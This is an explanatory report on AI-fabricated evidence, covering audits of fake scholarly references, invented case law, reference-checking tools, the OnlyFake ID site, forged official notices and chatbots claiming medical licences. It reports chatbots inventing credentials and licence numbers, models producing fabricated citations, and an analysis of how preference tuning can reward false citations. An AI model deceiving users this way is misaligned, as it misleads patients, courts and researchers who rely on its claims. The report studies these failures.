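The largest audit is also by Zhao and colleagues, who examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched scholarly databases for each title. About 1.5% remained unmatched after cleaning, before a last check against Google Scholar. Many of the leftovers were real works that the databases lacked or titles that software had garbled. The team therefore took the unmatched share before ChatGPT as the normal level of clerical and technical error, and attributed only the increase to language models:

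fabricated references ≈ N × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

If the unmatched share rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, for example, a batch of 100,000 references would contain about 400 fabrications. In August 2025 the increase was 0.39 percentage points on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Extending the trend to December gave a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. The method cannot identify which references are fake. It also assumes that the rate of ordinary errors did not change. This seems reasonable, because the rate had been stable until late 2022 and the increase in unmatched references was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

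For a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier against the matching PubMed records, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). When a reference didn't match its record, they called it a reference error if the cited title existed elsewhere and a fabrication if the title appeared in none of four databases. They found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and was one in 277 in 2026 up to 18 February. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the system's precision as 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications. The team did not estimate how many fabrications it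 missed.

The *Lancet* audit probably missed many fabricated references. Both teams studied PubMed Central, where the papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 fabrications per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of that year, about 27 times fewer. This is most likely because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the *Lancet* audit could catch it only if the reference carried another work's identifier. Zhao's method includes references with no identifier, but it could count real works as fakes if authors have begun to cite more obscure sources. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, which is better established than either total.

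Sakai and colleagues used software to search for the titles of works cited in 17,842 papers presented at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three language-processing conferences, in 2024 and 2025. The software flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked flagged references by hand, counting a work as fabricated if they found nothing, or if the closest match differed in at least two details such as authors and venue. They confirmed fabrications in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They stopped at the first fabrication in each paper, so the total number of fabricated references is unknown. Nine in ten flagged papers had no confirmed fabrications, which shows how easily a simple title search can flag clerical errors as fabrications.

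Denny and colleagues were even stricter, and didn't count a reference with missing authors unless it also contained something demonstrably false. Only 30 of their 464 candidates qualified. At the main conference in their field, the number of confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

An audit can also report fabricated citations that don't exist. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced, then withdrew the figure in November after a reader asked about it. The software had read the references from PDF files, where it joined identifiers to the words that followed and mistook pieces of tables for citations. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was a fabricated reference. The corrected rate is 0.14%, and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations.

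### Who gets the credit

Some fabricated references credit people who don't exist. Those that credit real researchers tend to name famous ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the authors credited in fabricated arXiv references with those in genuine references from the same month and field. The falsely credited authors had 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Something like this would follow from the singleton argument, since a model can easily produce a name that recurs across thousands of reference lists.

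A fabricated citation that names a real researcher is false attribution, and that person may never find out. A few such citations might raise the researcher's citation count, but they can also attach the researcher's name to a claim they would reject. Authors who cite non-existent work are usually less established. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

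Existing checks miss most fabricated references. The same team estimates that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The researchers also compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85% of the non-existent references remained after peer review.

### Fabricated case law

A case citation gives a court, a date and usually a volume and page, so a lawyer with a legal database can check it in moments, and the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them $5,000 on 22 June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, lists ten fabricated cases in the matter.

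The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) noted that by May 2025 the database had 116 cases from 12 countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December. According to the legal technology company Vaquill, the database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. It had grown by about five cases a day since December. The database covers decisions that mention the problem, so it misses fabrications that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and contributors looking harder.

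Sanctions vary widely. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides.

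Responsibility is harder to assign when several lawyers sign a brief. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors.

Fines have not stopped the practice. A fine can deter a deliberate forger, but a lawyer who believes that a case is real sees no risk of a penalty, so a duty to check may work better than a larger fine. UNC Law Library reports that Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate.

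### How well reference checkers work

Reference-checking programs split a bibliography into fields, search for each work in scholarly databases and flag anything that doesn't match. They are cheap to run. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their program, RefChecker, on all of a conference's papers for about $0.04 each.

The problem with programs that detect fabricated citations is false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked 104 references from three documents by hand and counted 33 as problematic, including invented references and ones with wrong details. They then tested five programs on the same 104 references.

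| Program | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Almost a third of the references in this test were bad, far more than an editor would normally see. If a conference received 10,000 references and 1% were bad, RefChecker would catch 97 of the 100 bad ones at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 5,020 good ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Three documents are too few to give reliable rates, but even a much better program would produce mostly false alarms if only 1% of references were bad.

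This makes some published totals hard to interpret. Russinovich and colleagues report that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely fabricated references. That figure comes from RefChecker and may include false alarms, though the team probably removed many of them by ignoring small discrepancies and running a second web search on unresolved references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 known fabrications from 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, about 1% of those accepted. It covers only known examples, so more may exist.

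General-purpose models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all genuine citations in one benchmark as fake. The benchmark's creators say their own tool, CiteAudit, is 97.2% accurate. If it wrongly flagged 2.8% of the good references in the batch of 10,000, it would still raise 277 false alarms, compared with 100 bad references.

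Programs that check citations also miss the best imitations. Nine references in İlter's audit mixed parts of real publications. Comparing author lists flagged only two of them, and five had titles so altered that the search never found the real work. Two of the nine had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so checking only the number would not have caught them.

A practical compromise is to start with papers that have several flagged references. In the data from Sakai and colleagues, only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. But two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references, so an editor who checked only the papers with the most flags would miss most of them.

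### Penalties for authors

According to Fortune (2026), a long-standing academic norm holds that even one fabricated citation is in principle enough to reject a paper. Publishers are now writing this into their rules. Denny and colleagues report that the computing society ACM may retract papers over integrity problems caused by AI. Some computing education venues list fabricated references as a reason to reject a submission without review. One journal forbids authors to resubmit the work, and arXiv has proposed lengthy bans. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks and issued a statement on rejecting papers for this reason.

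The University of Eastern Finland reports in *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have imported a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They would rather give authors checking tools and encourage corrections. Their argument is persuasive for a single bad entry, but authors are still responsible for opening the papers they cite, and many seem not to. In a survey of 94 researchers, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 41.5% paste ready-made reference records into their bibliographies without checking them.

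A sensible penalty would depend on how many citations are fabricated and how much the paper relies on them. A person should also check the citations before any penalty, since a ban based on software warnings alone would punish many authors whose references are real.

### Whether a false reference makes the findings false

A fabricated reference in the introduction to an experiment doesn't change the data. A mathematical proof that credits a lemma to a nonexistent paper is still valid if the lemma is true. Sakai and colleagues similarly point out that conferences accepted the affected papers for their substantive contributions. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis proposes that conferences give less weight to surveys of related work and judge papers mainly on the significance of their findings.

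The defence is much weaker for a review article, whose conclusions rest on the studies it cites. In the *Lancet* audit, the fabrication rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other types of paper. In one 2025 paper on a technique for urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. According to CIDRAP, each was tailored to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. A surgeon who used those references to choose between two operations would be relying on evidence that does not exist. Some fabricated references from the affected papers have already reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland. The defence also fails in court, where a lawyer likewise cites a precedent as the authority for an argument.

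A fabricated reference may be a sign of wider carelessness even if it supports no important claim. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, yet Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of non-existent references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts the moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Fabricated references therefore seem to occur alongside other faults that moderators notice. None of these audits tested whether the experiments in affected papers are harder to replicate, so it is unclear how much one fake reference should lower a reader's trust in a paper's findings.

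## Forged seals, identity documents and professional licences

Generative models can imitate the authority of a government by producing images of official documents, such as a passport or a governor's order, or statements that a chatbot holds a professional licence. A registry check would expose most of these claims, but they succeed with people who cannot run one or see no reason to.

### OnlyFake

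Between about 2021 and 2024, a website called OnlyFake sold images of fake identity documents. Its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers could order driving licences for all fifty US states, Social Security cards, and passports for the US and about 56 other countries. They paid in cryptocurrency and could buy discounted packages of up to 1,000 documents.

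Nazarenko first made fakes by hand. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), which draws on interviews with him and on court records, reports that a single good document took up to a week. OnlyFake charged $15 for one. At a week each, the minimum of 10,000 documents that prosecutors cite would have taken one forger about 190 years.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. Prosecutors attribute the site's automation and scale to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*. But by Cox's account, the site was already producing documents automatically before Nazarenko added generative AI.

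The published figures don't quite match. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, yet Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. Earning that much would take 80,000 sales at full price, and more with bulk discounts. The site may have sold far more than 10,000 documents, some customers may have paid more than $15, or the cryptocurrency may have gained value after they paid it.

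Prosecutors say the fakes let customers get round the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run to prevent money laundering, but their announcement names no institution that accepted one. One acceptance became public in February 2024, when a reporter testing the site got one of its documents through the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Cox adds that North Korean fake IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, also used OnlyFake. FBI agents bought five documents in May and June 2024, and all five arrived as advertised, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. The purchases don't show how often the site's documents deceived anyone.

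At $15, a fake doesn't need to be very good. If a checker catches a share *c* of fakes and judges each one independently, the average cost of getting one accepted is

price / (1 − c)

which comes to $150 if the checker catches 90% of them, $1,500 at 99% and $15,000 at 99.9%. An account for laundering money could easily be worth more than $1,500. Independence is doubtful, however. Documents from one website resemble each other, so a checker that has learned to recognise one may reject them all, while a checker that has never seen one may accept nearly all of them. Banks might therefore gain more from sharing examples of known fakes than from looking harder at each picture.

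The offence carries up to 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a Manhattan federal judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. He also forfeited what he had earned from the business, which had run for about three years. Cox found him living in Asia, aged 28, after a period in immigration detention. In the meantime, OnlyFake had inspired copycats, and the FBI shut down some of its competitors.

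### What a picture of a document leaves out

OnlyFake needed to produce only an image of a passport, because many financial institutions let new customers submit a scan or photograph. A physical passport is difficult to counterfeit because of its paper, its hologram and above all its chip, but an image lacks most of that protection.

| Feature | What protects it from forgery | Does the protection survive in a photograph? |
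|---|---|---|
| Seal, letterhead, handwritten signature | Details that outsiders get wrong | Yes, but it was weak to begin with |
| Hologram, raised print, special paper | Materials and equipment | Mostly not |
| Passport chip | The issuing state's private key | No |
| Square code signed by the issuer | The issuer's private key | Yes |
| Licence, case or invoice number | The issuer's records | Yes, if someone looks it up |

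The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's details and portrait, and the issuing state's digital signature over them. A passport reader at the border checks that signature, so a forger cannot alter the details unnoticed. The forger could still try to copy the whole chip, including the signature. Many chips guard against this with their own secret key, which never leaves the chip. The passport reader sends a fresh random number, and only a chip that holds the key can compute the right reply.

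Signed codes are cheaper, because an issuer can print them on paper. The EU's Covid certificates used a QR code that held the person's name, the vaccination record and a digital signature that any official scanner could check. A copy of the code was as valid as the original, so whoever scanned it had to compare the name with another proof of identity. In October 2021, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler passed the official check because somebody had used a real issuing system to sign them.

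People who judge a document by its looks can reject a genuine one as well as accept a fake. On 25 June 2026, police in Shibuya, Tokyo, asked a Nepalese man for identification and arrested him because they thought his residence card was fake. The card was genuine, but Japan had been issuing the new type for eleven days and the officers did not know about it, according to The Straits Times' *Man mistakenly nabbed in Tokyo by police officers* (2026). They held him for about an hour. Japanese residence cards contain a chip, so a card reader would probably have shown on the spot that his was genuine.

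That November, also in Shibuya, a man said his wallet had been stolen, asked a stranger for a loan and showed him a driving licence on his phone. News On Japan's *Fake YouTuber Swindles Strangers with AI Driver's License in Shibuya* reports that police say AI generated the picture, have arrested a 27-year-old and estimate total losses at 3 million yen. The stranger had no card reader or access to licensing records, and a picture on a phone has no chip to read. If the allegation is true, the stranger needed a reason to distrust a licence shown only on a phone.

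### Official notices, receipts and medical records

Most official papers have no chip or signed code. On 2 December 2026, local media reported that Mississippi's Department of Public Safety was warning residents about an AI-generated post posing as a safety advisory from the governor (SuperTalk Mississippi, *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory*, 2026). The fake announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events from 1 January 2027. It carried state seals, agency identifiers and an invented signature (Bureau of AI incident register, *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, 2026). Nobody has reported who made it.

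The advisory also had a QR code, which the department told people not to scan. An ordinary QR code just holds a web address chosen by whoever makes the document. A reader who uses the code to check a forged notice is therefore relying on the forger, much like the apartment managers who wrote to the author of the false job offers. The department advised people to look for announcements on the state's official channels, which is a proper registry check because a statewide ban on bonfires would certainly appear there.

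The content of a fake sometimes gives it away. Lead Stories' *FAKE UK 'Notice Of Compulsory Military Service'* (2026) traced a supposed British call-up notice to OpenAI's tools. The notice told recruits to prepare by playing *Call of Duty* and watching *Saving Private Ryan*, so a reader could dismiss it without studying the letterhead. A fake about something mundane, such as restrictions on trail rides, is harder to spot from its content.

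Private documents are harder to look up. A court in Shanghai's Yangpu district convicted a man surnamed Yang of extorting money from restaurants between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Qianlong's *当 AI 让造假门槛变低 我们还能分辨真假吗？* (2026). After eating at a restaurant or ordering from it, he claimed that the food had made him and his girlfriend ill, and supported the claim with AI-made diagnosis certificates for acute gastroenteritis, medical records, electronic invoices and pictures of vomit. He collected 2,500 yuan, about $350, and tried to get over 7,000 yuan more.

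It is unclear whether the papers persuaded anybody. Yang threatened to complain to regulators and post bad reviews, and many owners paid because they feared for their reputation. Some may have suspected a fraud but paid to avoid an argument. Owners would have had trouble checking the diagnosis, since a hospital should not discuss a patient with a restaurant. The invoices would have been easier to check, because China runs public websites for verifying electronic ones.

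Yang confessed and repaid the money, and the owners forgave him. The court gave him a suspended four-month sentence and fined him 2,000 yuan. The sums were tiny for document fraud, and easy forgery may add more frauds of this size than large ones.

Whether people can spot such documents by eye depends on how much of the image is artificial. A reporter whose trial appears in the same article found obvious flaws in images that an AI system had generated from scratch, including muddled profile pictures and stiff lettering. When the system had altered part of a genuine photograph, the reporter could hardly tell. This was one person's informal trial, but the result makes sense because most of a partly altered photograph is still real.

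Software may do better. Ling Li of Fudan University told the reporter that even very realistic fakes differ from an original in lighting, sharpness and colour encoding, and that professional tools can find these traces. This is an expert's judgement with no error rate, and it probably applies best to the original file. Messaging apps compress pictures, which removes some of the finest traces, and a restaurant owner usually sees only the compressed copy.

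Reports of successful detection can also make forgeries seem easier to catch than they are. Qianlong describes a landlord in Hubei who submitted AI-made photographs of utility meters as evidence in a lawsuit. The judge immediately recognised them as fake and reprimanded the landlord. Cases like this reach the news because the forgery failed. A forged meter reading that a court accepted would look like any other exhibit and go unreported.

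### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

Chatbots can claim official authority in text alone. In 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reported on therapist characters that users had made with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots. When the reporter pressed them for credentials, they invented licence numbers, practices and degrees. One said it had a doctorate, a board certification and more than ten years' experience with depression and anxiety. It gave a licence number, named the websites where the reporter could verify it and offered to help with the steps, according to a later 404 Media article about US senators who had written to Meta demanding answers.

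A human impostor usually avoids telling a client where to look up a licence, so a person's offer to help with the check is some evidence of honesty. A model can produce the same offer effortlessly, with no fear of the result and without anyone intending it to seem convincing. The offer is therefore a surface mark like any other, and a client who finds it reassuring and skips the check still doesn't know whether the licence is real.

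In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state to investigate Meta and Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters. For the complaint, the federation built a chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. According to 404 Media, the bot still said that it was licensed in North Carolina and was working on a licence in Florida, and it gave a fake licence number when asked.

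Pennsylvania sued the developer of Character.AI on 1 May 2026. An investigator from its Department of State had opened an account and found a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that when the investigator spoke of feeling sad, empty and unmotivated, the chatbot offered to schedule a mental health assessment and said it could prescribe medication. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Spotlight PA (2026), it also claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania licence. The licence number it gave was invalid.

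Smith (2026), the editor of a local news site, tried another of the platform's characters, "Medical professional", on 5 May, the day the governor announced the suit and eleven months after the coalition's complaint. The character replied that it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional".

These tests prove that the problem existed on two large platforms, but not how common it was. The testers chose characters with medical titles and asked about credentials, much as Getty's lawyers used prompts likely to bring out the watermark. Emilie had more than 45,000 interactions with users, according to Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026), but nobody has published how many of them mentioned a licence. If one in a hundred did, and Emilie always answered as it answered the investigator, it made more than 450 false claims. Character.AI could count the actual number from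 its logs.

### How a persona produces a licence number

A character of this kind is usually a general language model plus a short text, the persona, that describes who the model should play. The program puts this text ahead of the conversation, and the model then produces each word according to its estimate of

P(next word | persona, conversation so far)

The model learned these probabilities from texts such as novels, scripts, interviews and clinic websites. When a patient in such a text asks a psychiatrist about a licence, the psychiatrist nearly always says yes, and may also mention a medical school and some years in practice. Because the persona is described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", "yes" becomes the most likely continuation, and details such as a university and a stint in Philadelphia would typically follow. Without a persona, most assistants would say that they are AI programs,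 because their developers train them to. But developers also train models to follow instructions and stay in a role, and the two kinds of training conflict on a role-play platform.

The model generates the licence number as it does the DOI of an invented paper, by following a format it has learned. Real papers have correct DOIs, but no correct licence number exists for Emilie because she corresponds to no real person. The model could answer truthfully only by saying that there is no licence, which would mean dropping the role.

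A made-up licence number can still belong to a real person. If a medical board uses six-digit numbers and has issued 100,000 of the million possible, a random guess would match a real doctor one time in ten, and a model that had learned which ranges are in use would match one more often. Something like this seems to have happened to WNEP, a Pennsylvania television station. It reported in a headline, which the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania included in a round-up of coverage, that the bot had given it "the medical license number of an actual doctor". The model may instead have memorised the number from a web page. Either way, a patient who typed it into the state's register would find a valid licence and would have to notice that the name was wrong. Using the number also falsely attributes the bot's advice to a real doctor.

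The federation's test bot is harder to explain, since its instructions told it not to claim a licence. One sentence of instruction may sometimes fail to outweigh the rest of the context, including the therapist role and a client who wants reassurance, though the evidence for this explanation is a single bot. Users of Stable Diffusion had similarly mixed results when they listed "watermark" among the things to avoid.

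Better-worded personas are therefore an unreliable remedy. A platform could instead use a separate program to check each reply and block claims to hold a licence before the user sees them. That program would not have a persona to maintain, and it could easily find a phrase like "my license number is". It would probably miss subtler claims, such as a mention of "my patients".

A chatbot's false claim to hold a licence falls somewhere between regurgitation and forgery, because no one has to intend fraud. The user who writes a therapist character may only want a convincing conversation, and the company may not know the character exists. But someone who talks to the character may be depressed and looking for treatment.

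### Disclaimers and the Pennsylvania lawsuit

Character.AI usually answers such complaints by saying that its characters are fictional and that a notice in every chat reminds users of this. Meta likewise labels AI Studio replies as AI-generated. The defence has some force, since an actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practising medicine, and nobody expects the actor to interrupt the show to say so. But the actor doesn't discuss a viewer's own symptoms with them or offer them an appointment.

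The character may also flatly contradict a notice at the edge of the screen. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a notice may not be enough to prevent harm. An analysis for the California Legislature quotes her as saying that chatbots create "an illusion that's very hard to break once cast". This is her expert opinion, and an experiment could test it by giving people the same conversation with and without the notice, then asking whether they thought the adviser had a licence.

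Disclaimers have done little to protect other businesses whose conduct contradicted them. OnlyFake told customers to use its products only "as a joke for friends", but Frank on Fraud reports that, according to the indictment, its customer service advised an undercover agent on using them at cryptocurrency exchanges. Character.AI's position is much stronger, since role-play is a real and popular use of its product and no one accuses it of coaching fraudsters.

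Pennsylvania's suit relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a valid licence. The state must therefore persuade a court that a company practises medicine or offers to when its software plays a psychiatrist. Emilie's offer to schedule an assessment probably helps the state more than the false licence number does, because it looks like an offer of treatment. In *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says it is seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the company's bots from posing as licensed professionals, and that the platform has more than 20 million monthly users. Texas has opened an investigation into Character.AI over characters that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

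### California's AB 489

California has made it illegal to falsely claim a health professional's licence, so a regulator there need not prove that anyone practised medicine. State law already made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use words or letters implying a right to practise a health profession, according to the summary of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). The bill extends those laws to AI. The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes that it prohibits anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system from stating or implying that a licensed professional provides its output. The governor signed the bill on 11 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

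The bill passed easily. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the health company Kaiser Permanente and several health workers' associations as supporters, and no opponents. One committee passed it 17 to 0. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, presented it as protection for children and the elderly in particular, who should be able to tell a member of their care team from a chatbot. Professional associations also benefit from keeping their titles exclusive, but that doesn't make the protection less useful to patients.

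The California Legislature's *California § 4999.9* (2025) gives the licensing board for the relevant profession jurisdiction over violations and lets it seek an injunction or a restraining order. The injunction matters because a board usually threatens to revoke a licence, and an AI company has none. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation, so a character that makes the same claim in hundreds of conversations could expose its operator to hundreds of violations.

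The law's scope is less certain. Epstein Becker Green reads it as covering professional terminology and even conversational tone, as well as a plain "I'm Dr. Smith" or letters after a name. A false licence number is an easy case on any reading, but tone is much harder to judge because a good symptom checker has to use medical words, and a calm, knowledgeable manner is part of what makes it useful. If boards pursued tone alone, companies might make honest products vaguer. A sensible board would start with titles and licence numbers, because it can prove those claims false from its own register.

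The law covers only health professions. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed lawyer or structural engineer in California would be illegal only under some other law.

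## Why training and readers reward the look of evidence

A model can learn the format of references and licence numbers just by being trained to predict text. Preference tuning can then make it more likely to produce them. People or other models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. If the judges tend to choose answers with references and don't check them, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, whether or not the references are real.

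### What a false citation earns

Suppose a reward model pays 1 point for each citation. A checker looks up a share *q* of them, and whenever it finds a false one, it takes back the point and deducts *k* more. If the checker never makes a mistake, the expected rewards are

true citation: 1

no citation: 0

false citation: (1 − q) − qk = 1 − q(1 + k)

A false citation therefore no longer gains points on average once *q* reaches 1/(1 + *k*). That means checking every citation if there is no penalty beyond the lost point, or 20% of them if the additional penalty is 4 points.

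| Share of citations checked (*k* = 4) | True citation | False citation | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

If even a few citations are checked, a true citation gets more reward on average than a false one, so tuning favours true citations when the model can produce them. On an obscure topic, the model may only be able to give a false citation or none. If fewer than 20% of citations are checked, a false citation gets more reward on average than none, and five false citations get five times as much as one.

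The threshold is higher for a model that is guessing. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*(1 + *k*) on average. A model that is right half the time would gain by guessing as long as the checker looked up fewer than 40% of its citations.

### How citations affect readers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. The links were either search results for the answer or links taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

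The paper's figures only weakly support its claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. In the regression, citations added 0.39 points and random links took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain that small could be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

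Participants hovered over a link, which revealed its web address, in only 9.8% of the answers that contained links. At that checking rate, a false citation in the example above would still earn about half a point on average, and deterring false citations would take a penalty of more than 9 points. Participants who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings, but they chose whether to check, so distrust may have led them to check rather than checking having lowered their trust.

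*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger randomised experiment, in which 4,927 American adults rated their trust in Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries on a 7-point scale. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 points. Even at the edge of the margin of error, the fall would be only about half the gain from adding links. But the other links still worked, so readers might react more strongly to an answer whose references were all false.

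Colour-coding each passage by certainty lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links raised it. Tuning models on ratings like these would favour links and discourage showing uncertainty.

Both experiments asked people how much they trusted an answer. Preference tuning usually relies on choices between two answers, and *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected choices of this kind. Users of a public website asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous search-assisted models and cast about 12,650 votes. The team then estimated how features of an answer changed its odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so one extra unit on the study's normalised scale multiplies the odds by e^0.209, or 1.23. That raises an even chance of winning to about 55%. A reward model trained on many thousands of votes could learn this preference, even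 though one reader would hardly notice it.

Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page it cited. In their analysis of user preference, citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Users seem to have rewarded both almost equally, although the researchers stress that the analysis is purely correlational. Longer answers, which have room for more links, also won more often. Some of the sources labelled irrelevant were loosely related to the claim, so the result may not apply to invented references.

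### How citations affect model judges

Developers often use models as judges because they cost less than people. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. The wrong answer in each pair had invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon, while the right one was plain. The team repeated the test with a warning about false authority. In another 500 pairs, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the right answer.

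| Judge | Wrong answer has fake citations | The same, with a warning | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

With fake citations present, Gemma scored little better than chance. An authoritative tone lowered scores much less. Both sets of questions came from the same collection, so the judges could probably answer most of them correctly, and the low scores in the first column are more likely due to the citations than to an inability to answer the questions.

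The warning may be less useful than it looks, because fake citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every cited answer would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include right answers with real citations. When asked to review its own verdicts for bias, Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes. Typically, it recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

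Citations make only some models more credulous. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and measured how seven models responded. Invented citations on true claims raised the error rate of all seven, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 points, and raised those of three others by up to 5. A citation seems to make Llama, Claude and GPT more suspicious in general, which helps with false claims and hurts with true ones. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

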